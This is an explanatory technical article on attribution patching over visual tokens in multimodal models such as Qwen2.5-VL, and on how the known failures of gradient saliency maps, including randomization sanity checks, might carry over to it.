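# Attribution patching on visual tokens and the known failures of gradient saliency maps

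## What do saliency maps and attribution patching compute?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. The scores, shown as a heatmap over the image, are used to explain why an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, labeled a picture "husky" rather than "wolf". Most saliency maps come from gradients, which standard software can compute for any network with little computation, and for years these maps were the main way to explain image classifiers. Their reputation suffered when researchers found that some maps hardly changed after they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, and that many others were noisy or depended on an arbitrary reference image.

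Attribution patching (AtP) uses the same gradients inside the network to estimate how the output would change if one internal value were replaced by the corresponding value from a different input. Researchers developed it on text-only language models. It is attractive for multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, because they turn one picture into hundreds or thousands of vectors, called visual tokens, and testing these one at a time is slow. AtP uses the same arithmetic as saliency maps, so it may have the same faults. Checking this requires knowing exactly what each method computes.

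### Gradients and the maps that come from them

A trained network is a fixed function. It takes in numbers (for a picture, the red, green and blue values of each pixel), transforms them layer by layer using its weights, and outputs a score for each possible answer. An answer's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities is called its logit. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

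A partial derivative is the change in one output number, say the logit for "husky", divided by a tiny change in one input number. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient, so the inputs don't have to be changed one by one. The pass starts at the chosen output and goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule to turn the derivatives with respect to each layer's output into derivatives with respect to its input. Training uses the same procedure to get the derivatives with respect to the weights.

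The plain gradient map dates from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method approximates the score f for class c near a given image x₀ by a linear function, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at x₀. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change of colour would change the score a lot. The map therefore measures sensitivity and does not directly measure how much of the current score each pixel accounts for.

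Gradient times input is meant to estimate how much each input feature adds to the output. In a linear model, that amount is exactly the feature's coefficient times its value, and gradient times input applies the same product to a network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) identifies it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. For raw pixel values, zero means black, so the map implicitly compares the picture with a black one.

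Both maps use the slope at a single point, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, so its slope at x = 2 is zero. Both maps therefore give x a score of zero there, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

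Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), needs an explicit reference input x′, the baseline. It takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages it, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For the i-th input number:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output under study and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1. Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calls at 20 to 300.

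IG has a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attribution scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because a classifier's score for it is near zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the whole prediction. Completeness constrains only the total, so many other ways of dividing that total among the pixels would also satisfy it.

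### How Qwen2.5-VL turns a picture into tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the network as a vector. A multimodal model must also convert images into a sequence of vectors. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is a convenient example because its weights are public and its design is typical. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a merger (other papers call it a projector or connector) and a language decoder.

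The model first resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into patches of 14×14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,280 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. Patches exchange information only within windows of at most 8×8 patches in 28 of these layers, and across the whole picture in the other four. By the end of the encoder, the vector for a patch of sky may therefore contain information about a bus at the opposite edge of the picture.

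The merger then joins the four vectors in each 2×2 block end to end and passes the result through a small two-layer network. The output is one visual token, a vector of the same length as the decoder's text vectors, which is 3,584 numbers in the version with about seven billion weights (7B). Each visual token represents a square of 28×28 pixels, so the image's sides must be multiples of 28. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the model then inserts these vectors into the decoder's input sequence like the embedding of any other token. From there on, the decoder treats picture and text alike.

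In the decoder, each position in the sequence has a residual vector, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones through several parallel heads, each with its own pattern of which positions draw on which. The MLP transforms each position separately. The model produces the answer at the last position, after the question, so a visual token can influence the answer only if attention heads copy its information to later positions.

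The Qwen Team's table lists 28 layers for the 7B decoder and four key/value heads per layer, but omits the number of query heads, which is what "heads" usually means. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) gives 28 query heads per layer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same number for the text model the decoder started from. This number also fits the decoder's hidden size of 3,584, which equals 28 heads times 128 numbers per head.

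Other models take in images differently. Llama-3.2-Vision uses dedicated cross-attention layers, as covered in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Gemma 4 12B has no encoder and projects 280 image tokens straight into the decoder, according to *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). What follows applies most directly to models that place visual tokens in the decoder's sequence, as Qwen2.5-VL does.

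### Activation patching

An activation is any value that the network computes between input and output, such as a residual vector at one layer and position, the output of one attention head, or the value of a single neuron. Activation patching tests whether an activation matters by replacing it and observing how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend taking the replacement from a second input that differs from the first in only one respect. If the second input is well chosen, the replacement changes only the feature of interest, whereas setting the activation to zero would disturb everything it contributes to. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, or resample ablation.

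Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the bus?" about two photographs that are identical except that the bus is red in one and blue in the other. We replace a chosen activation in the run on the red bus, the *base run*, with its value from the run on the blue bus, the *source run*. A metric M summarises the answer as one number, here the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". If a is the activation's value in the base run, the patch direction δ is its source-run value minus a, so a + δ is the source-run value.

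Activation patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and record M.
3. Run it on the base input again, overwrite the chosen activation with a + δ, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the old M from the new one.

The result is the exact effect:

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If the activation carries the colour of the bus, M falls sharply and the effect is a large negative number, but if it is unrelated to the colour, M hardly changes. The two photographs need the same dimensions so that their visual tokens line up.

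The choice of base photograph also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts activations from a corrupted input into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, from denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. If the answer requires two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one doesn't break it.

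*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, a recent paper, applies exact patching to four model families. Its base run adds enough random noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, and its source run uses the same image without noise. The experimenters restore one component at a time and record the change in the logit difference (correct token minus an incorrect one), which is the exact effect defined above.

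### The gradient estimate

Computing each effect exactly takes a separate forward pass. Attribution patching avoids this, and was introduced in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which later papers date to 2022 or 2023. The write-up describes a project he began at the AI company Anthropic, and he gives much of the credit to the team there. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, trace the mathematical expansion behind attribution patching to work by Figurnov and by Molchanov and their colleagues in 2016 and 2017. Nanda's contribution was to apply the expansion to patching.

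The step is a first-order Taylor expansion. For a small enough δ, a smooth function changes by roughly its slope times the distance:

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ

The symbol ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, taken in the unaltered base run. Moving M(a) to the left gives the exact effect on one side and its estimate on the other:

AtP = ∇M(a)·δ

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. For example, if an activation had two numbers instead of 3,584, and was (1, 2) in the base run and (0.5, 3) in the source run, δ would be (−0.5, 1). With a gradient of (2, 0.3), the estimate would be −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so the patch should lower M by about 0.7. The approximation error is the exact effect minus the AtP estimate.

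Like gradient times input, AtP multiplies a gradient by a difference, but it uses the difference between a base-run activation and a source-run activation instead of the difference between a pixel and zero. The source run therefore serves as the baseline. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs, as IG does, turns AtP into AtP-IG. Nanda remarked that integrated gradients, normally applied to a model's inputs, transfer easily to its internal activations.

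Three passes are enough for every component in the network:

1. A forward pass on the source input. Save all activations.
2. A forward pass on the base input. Save all activations and compute M.
3. A backward pass from M through the base run. Save the gradient at every activation.

After that, each score takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum over numbers already in memory, with no further pass through the model.

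One backward pass can approximate the results of thousands of patching experiments because all the derivatives are taken at the same network state, the unaltered base run. Each exact patch creates a different altered state, which has to be computed separately. To find the derivative of M at an early layer, the chain rule has to pass through every later layer, so it also produces the gradients at the intermediate activations. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that one ordinary backward pass therefore computes all the gradients they need. Software usually discards these intermediate gradients, but AtP keeps them. The gradient at an early visual token covers all its routes to the answer, through every later head and MLP, but only to first order.

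This derivation holds for any activation of any differentiable network, so AtP also applies to visual tokens. How accurate the approximation is for them is an empirical question, and Nanda's own tests were on GPT-2 Small, a text model.

### The cost for one image

Take a picture of 1,008×1,008 pixels. Both sides are multiples of 28, so Qwen2.5-VL leaves the size alone and cuts it into 72×72 = 5,184 patches. Merging in blocks of four gives 36×36 = 1,296 visual tokens. With 28 decoder layers, patching the residual vector of every visual token as it enters every layer takes 1,296 × 28 = 36,288 forward passes for a single pair of images. With 28 heads in each layer, patching each head's output at each visual token takes 1,016,064. The counts for other kinds of component follow from the same architecture:

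| Component, at each of 1,296 visual tokens | Number per layer | Exact patches over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | 1 | 36,288 |
| Key vector (shared by seven heads) | 4 | 145,152 |
| Attention head output | 28 | 1,016,064 |
| MLP neuron | 18,944 | 687,439,872 |

At an assumed ten passes a second, patching the residual vectors for one image pair would take about an hour, and patching the heads would take about 28 hours. For a study of a hundred image pairs, the heads alone would take nearly four months on one machine.

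AtP scores every row of the table with the same two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly four forward passes. For the attention heads, activation patching takes about 250,000 times as much compute as AtP. In Nanda's own example, the text model GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt, it took about 30,000 times as much. Most of the difference is due to the number of tokens, since the image takes up many more tokens than his prompt.

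These ratios somewhat overstate AtP's advantage. An exact patch at layer 20 does not require recomputing layers 1 to 19, which saves about half the work on average across layers. Patches to last-layer heads at image positions can be skipped, because no later layer carries their output to the answer. Nanda also calls the comparison "somewhat unfair" because a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch position by position only for the heads that mattered.

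Smaller images also require fewer passes. In experiments by Bhutani and colleagues, the median image produced 132 tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B, which preceded Qwen2.5-VL and also has 28 layers. Patching every residual vector for such an image takes 3,696 passes, or a few minutes at the same assumed speed. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, always uses 576 tokens. Exact patching is therefore practical for residual vectors and small images, and the case for AtP depends on large images, fine-grained components and long lists of image pairs.

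### A quantity to check the estimate against

When a saliency map highlights the snow behind a husky, there is usually no settled way to tell whether the map is right. Wang and colleagues point out that a picture with d pixel values has d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. One common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the prediction score falls. But the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the map lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. This penalizes a map for marking the leaf under a butterfly even if the classifier uses the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the artefacts of altering an image from faults in the model or the attribution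 method.

That is why they turned to axioms, formal properties that any good method ought to have. Axioms narrow the choice of method but don't fully determine it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, grants that several sets of axioms single out IG, but adds that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path from baseline to input in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where reasonable methods give different scores. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs from baseline to real value, gives each of them ½. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over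 the other is "somewhat subjective".

We can apply activation patching to the same function, with (1, 3) as the base run and (0, 0) as the source run. Replacing either x₁ or x₂ with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an exact effect of −1. AtP correctly estimates −1 for x₁, but it estimates 0 for x₂ because a small change in x₂ at (1, 3) doesn't change the minimum. The estimate for x₂ is objectively off by 1, which a single forward pass can confirm.

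The exact effect is defined only once the base run, source run, metric and component are fixed. In this example, swapping the two runs makes both exact effects 0, because raising only one number doesn't change the minimum. Even if an estimate is accurate, the exact effect may not be the right quantity to measure. A saliency map could in principle be checked against an exact effect too, if gradient times input were read strictly as a prediction of what happens when one pixel turns black. But people usually read heatmaps to learn which parts of the picture were responsible, and no experiment can test that until someone specifies what those parts would be replaced with.

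Users of AtP already check its results with real patching. Nanda proposed using AtP to generate hypotheses, then patching the highest-scoring components for real. Kramár and colleagues included the same step in a procedure they call verification, which goes down the AtP ranking from the top and patches each component exactly to weed out false positives. Both applied AtP to text.

Bhutani and colleagues did something similar with visual tokens. Their base run used a blurred, noisy, dark or otherwise degraded picture that the model got wrong, and their source run used the clean original, which it got right. They ranked the image tokens with the AtP formula, using the log-probability of the model's answer on the clean picture as the metric. They then actually replaced the top-ranked tokens and counted how often the right answer returned. In the vision encoders of four models, including Qwen2-VL-7B,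 replacing 12 to 23 top-ranked tokens recovered half as many answers as replacing all of them. Matching that recovery with tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many. This is direct evidence that the ranking of visual tokens is informative. However, the test replaced tokens in groups, so it does not show how close any one token's score is to its exact effect.

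## Would the scores change if the model's weights were random?

Saliency researchers had no exact effect to compare their maps with, but they could still look for faults that would rule a map out. One such fault is that the map stays the same when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so such a map cannot be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a set of randomization tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

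The original results were mixed. The plain gradient passed the test, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which alter the rules of the backward pass, failed outright. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input changed when the weights were randomized, but they could still look like the input. This result matters most for visual tokens, because AtP also multiplies a gradient by another term. People often remember only that gradient maps failed. Even a careful follow-up, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), credits the original paper with showing that most gradient-based methods ignore the parameters.

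### How the tests work

In cascading randomization, experimenters replace the trained weights with random ones one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, and recompute the map after each step until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. In layer-by-layer randomization, they randomize one layer and keep all the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone.

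Label randomization changes the training data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a fresh network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than chance on new pictures. If a map reflects the relation between pictures and their labels, it should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels. These experiments used small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

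Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of how alike two maps were. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. A Spearman correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern window by window, and the fourth correlated the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure came out within 0.005 of zero. A clearly positive value after randomization therefore means that part of the map has survived.

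### What happened to each map

Besides the gradient, gradient times input and IG, the study covered guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs, where it also sets negative gradients to zero. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a coarse grid for each of many features. It weights each grid by the feature's average gradient and adds the grids up. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

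| Map | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, IG | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, digit remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes somewhat, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Counted as a failure with guided backpropagation |

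One of the failures involved an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age. Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for a trained Inception v4 network and for a copy with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. Such a map is a processed copy of the X-ray, so it can't show why the trained network misjudged a child's age.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed in the same high range as that of the two methods that failed. Its smooth, coarse maps may be enough to keep SSIM high, but whether Grad-CAM passes still depends on the similarity measure.

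The result for integrated gradients (IG) depends on how the maps are compared. In a test photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed recognizable in the IG map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. SSIM, an edge-based measure and the rank correlation of absolute values all showed strong similarity to the original map. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Roughly the same pixels still had large scores, though the original division into evidence for and against the label was lost.

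A linear model explains this. If f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every input, and IG with baseline x′ gives pixel i the score (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount because of an error in the integral, which doesn't affect their argument.) With random w, the gradient map is white noise. With a black baseline, the IG map is the image with each pixel multiplied by a random number, so dark areas stay near zero and bright areas get large scores of random sign. The absolute values of these scores form a noisy copy of the image.

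The architecture can also make an object's outline appear in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. Across a patch of plain sky, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern of active ReLUs differs. Even an untrained network of this kind therefore produces maps like those of an edge detector.

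### Why altered backward passes fail

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is a well-defined quantity that depends on the weights of every layer between them. Guided backpropagation does not compute this gradient. At each ReLU, it passes a signal back only if the signal is positive and the unit was active in the forward pass. In an ordinary backward pass, "husky" and "wolf" differ partly in which units receive positive gradients and which receive negative ones, and the guided rule removes the negative ones at every layer.

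In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) concluded from theory that guided backpropagation and the older, related DeconvNet method essentially recover part of the image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. The maps' resemblance to the image explains why they are both easier to read than plain gradients and less specific to the class. Adebayo and colleagues note that the theory holds under certain conditions, particularly random Gaussian weights, and that their own experiments agree with it.

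Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite *When Explanations Lie* by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) on the general failure of altered backward rules. A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a rule multiplies the signal at every layer by a matrix with no negative entries, such as the one with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). After three layers, a signal that starts as (1, 0) for "husky" becomes (13, 8), and one that starts as (0, 1) for "wolf" becomes (8, 5). The ratios of the first number to the second are 1.63 and 1.60, so the two classes give almost the same map even though their starting signals had nothing in common. The maps still differ in brightness, but heatmap software usually rescales that. An ordinary backward pass also multiplies by one matrix per layer, but those matrices have both positive and negative entries, and in a wide network they make different starting signals similar far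 more slowly.

Whether an altered rule does damage also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and IG, each with and without averaging over noisy copies, on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored how much the maps changed on six visual criteria. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, while on Faster R-CNN the two guided versions scored 1 and the two IG versions scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to alter, so the method acts like the plain gradient there. They concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they scored 15 detections by eye, but the point about ReLUs doesn't depend on the sample. Qwen2.5-VL uses smooth activation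 functions where older networks have ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no literal counterpart in it. Other changes to the backward pass do have counterparts, because the derivatives of attention and normalization can also be replaced.

### Disputes over the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that a method can fail the randomization test because of the images, even when the method is not at fault. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the right map for a trained network marks the digit. A random network that merely preserves the image also gives a map that marks the digit, so the two maps agree. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since most show one centered object.

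Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the correct map would differ from the outline of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. On these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks differed clearly. With the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both. Guided backpropagation therefore depends at least partly on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on made-up tasks, so their result doesn't show that the map of the bone-age X-ray can be trusted, but it does show that a failure on single-object pictures is weak evidence about the method.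 They also concluded that a carefully run test may be too easy to pass to separate one method from another.

To investigate the in-between result, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran cascading randomization on Inception with ordinary IG and with a version that leaves out the multiplier (x − x′). Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third step on, and SSIM was about half as high as with it. Most of the bird still visible in the ordinary IG maps had come from the photograph. They repeated the test on BERT, a text model, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. There, randomization changed the IG scores with or without the multiplier. To get one score per word, they added up the scores for the hundreds of numbers in its vector. Those numbers have no visual pattern, and their positive and negative scores largely cancel.

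Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized using the randomization test to rank methods. They first replaced the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method with its own backward rules, were better than the gradient, gradient times input or IG at finding the regions that mattered to the classifier. The order was reversed in the randomization test.

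They gave two reasons. One is that noise passes. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. A map made by a random number generator would do splendidly, and gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so part of their good result may be due to noise.

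The other reason is that some layers stay trained. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of the classifier VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomized everything above. LRP maps still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, and still ignored a lake and a lawn. If the lower layers don't respond to the lawn, the layers above can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map has to leave the lawn blank before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. By their formula, if every activation in one region is at least ten times as large as any in another region of the same size, the chance that the weaker region contributes more to a randomly weighted neuron is about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, even the output may stay similar. After they randomized single layers of ResNet-34,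 the logits for the thousand ImageNet classes still correlated clearly with the original ones.

Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to the weights. They advise using the test only as a yes-or-no check for an effect of randomization, never as a reason to prefer the method whose map changed more. They suggest leaving out features that the trained layers already ignore, or the part of the map that travels through skip connections, but grant that these fixes are hard to define for networks in general. They also cite a 2018 reply by two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, showing that IG passes cascading randomization if the attributions keep their signs.

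Guided backpropagation remains in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) included it as a baseline on VGG16, with a layer chosen for it. It beat IG at placing its scores on the object (0.632 against 0.554) and on the paper's tests that remove high-scoring regions. On one of the removal tests, where lower is better, guided backpropagation got 3.28 and IG 4.84, but a random map got 3.57, so that test is weak evidence against IG. A map that outlines the main object will do well on all such tests if the classifier uses the object, as most classifiers do, even if the outline comes straight from the photograph. Only the randomization test checks whether a map shows what a particular network has learned, as opposed to where the object is, which also helps to explain the puzzle that Binder and colleagues started from.

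### What a random gradient would draw over visual tokens

The studies above tested image classifiers, object detectors and a text classifier. Their consequences for AtP on visual tokens are inferred from the AtP formula and the design of Qwen2.5-VL.

Suppose the gradient in ∇M(a)·δ carried no information at all and each of its numbers were an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The score is then a sum of terms gₖδₖ, where gₖ is random and δₖ is fixed by the two images. A sum of independent Gaussian terms is itself Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

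σ²δ₁² + σ²δ₂² + … = σ²‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch direction, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖. The average size of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

expected |AtP| = √(2/π) σ‖δ‖ ≈ 0.80 σ‖δ‖

If σ is about the same at every token, a map of score magnitudes is on average a map of ‖δ‖, which shows where the two images differ. That map does not depend on the trained weights of the later layers.

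In the example of the red bus and the blue bus, suppose ‖δ‖ is 40 at tokens on the bus and 4 elsewhere, where it isn't quite zero because the encoder mixes some information across the picture. With a random gradient, a token on the bus gets a score ten times as large, on average, as a token in the background. If the two tokens' gradients are independent, the bus token has the larger score about 94% of the time. The heatmap would show a bus. A reader would take this as evidence that the model finds the color of the bus by looking at the bus, but the map would look much the same for a model that had learned nothing.

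The reassuring result on text doesn't carry over to visual tokens. AtP adds up thousands of products, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues did for each word, and this cancels any pattern among the 3,584 numbers inside δ. But the sum still grows with the length of δ. The multiplier varied little in their text model, so there was little variation for the scores to reflect, whereas in a pair of photographs that differ in one object, ‖δ‖ can vary enormously from token to token. They also measured similarity using signed scores, which gives a result near zero when the signs are random, even if the magnitudes have hardly changed.

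Randomizing only the language decoder would leave the pattern in place. The visual tokens come from the trained encoder and merger, so at the decoder's input δ is exactly the same with random decoder weights as with trained ones. The layers then only add to it, so

δ at layer ℓ = δ at the input + changes in what layers 1 to ℓ − 1 added

The first term keeps the shape of the object unless the random layers add vectors large enough to obscure it. Binder and colleagues studied the same situation when they kept the lower half of VGG-16, except that here a trained encoder replaces the trained lower layers and the residual stream replaces the skip connections.

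Randomizing the encoder as well wouldn't remove the pattern. Patches with identical pixels in both photographs enter the encoder as identical vectors, whatever the weights, so δ starts at exactly zero outside the bus. Most of the encoder's layers can spread differences only within small windows, and the encoder also has residual connections. If the source image is blurred instead, the largest pixel differences lie along edges, because blurring removes fine detail, and a random gradient would then give scores close to an edge detector's output. If the source run has equal noise on every visual token, ‖δ‖ is about the same everywhere, so the scores from a random gradient wouldn't outline an object.

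The signs of the scores offer only limited protection. Over many random decoders, each token's score is positive half the time, so signed similarity to the trained map averages out near zero. But within a single random decoder, the tokens can agree with one another. If random weights spread attention almost evenly, nearly the same gradient vector reaches every visual token, and changing the bus from red to blue probably shifts all the bus tokens in a similar direction. The whole bus then gets the same sign, which is positive or negative at random. A test therefore needs more than one random decoder. Averaging the absolute scores over many image pairs doesn't help, because it preserves the 0.80σ‖δ‖.

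Training can align the gradient with δ. The AtP score equals ‖∇M‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with an average |cos θ| of about 0.80/√3,584, or 0.013. A much larger value at the tokens on the bus would suggest that the later layers respond to the particular change that δ makes there. The 0.013 figure assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of real activations, so random decoders would give a fairer comparison. A map of ‖δ‖ is also a useful comparison and needs no gradient. The top AtP-ranked image tokens recovered answers much faster than tokens in random order, but ranking by ‖δ‖ alone might also beat random order, so this result doesn't isolate what the gradient contributes.

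### Random networks have real effects

Explanations other than saliency maps can also look plausible on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar cases from AI, some involving causal methods that, like activation patching, intervene on activations. For example, Méloux and colleagues obtained explanations of random networks using circuit discovery, and Sutter and colleagues did so using causal abstraction.

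Its own experiments use probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. In a second experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small text model. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after all the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model did significantly better by its last layers, but most of what a probe could find there was already in the embeddings. This experiment is similar to giving trained visual tokens to a random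 decoder, but with text.

Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "latents" at a time, each ideally standing for one concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies, including one kind that kept the trained embeddings. A language model then described each sampled latent and used the description to pick out the tokens that activated it. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They worked no better than chance when each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so their success depends on structure already in the text. Another measurement did separate trained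 from random networks. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random copies most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

In possible defense of the method, Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network still computes something, for instance by preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may describe that computation faithfully. This defense holds for patching. If Qwen2.5-VL is given a random decoder and one visual token of the red bus is replaced with its counterpart from the blue bus, the logits at the last position will change. M is now arbitrary, because a random decoder's preference between "red" and "blue" is meaningless, but the change in M is real and activation patching measures it exactly. For a small enough δ, AtP matches activation patching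 in any smooth network, so the exact effects of a random decoder would also be largest, on average, where the images differ most, and a bus-shaped AtP map of those effects can be accurate.

If a saliency map stays the same after the weights are randomized, the method is suspect, but an unchanged attribution patching (AtP) map first has to be compared with the exact effects it estimates. If the exact effects changed, AtP has missed what the weights do. If they also stayed about the same, AtP may be working well, and the mistake would be to read the map as evidence of something the model learned. A large change in the AtP map is only weak support for the method, since a noisy estimate would change as well.

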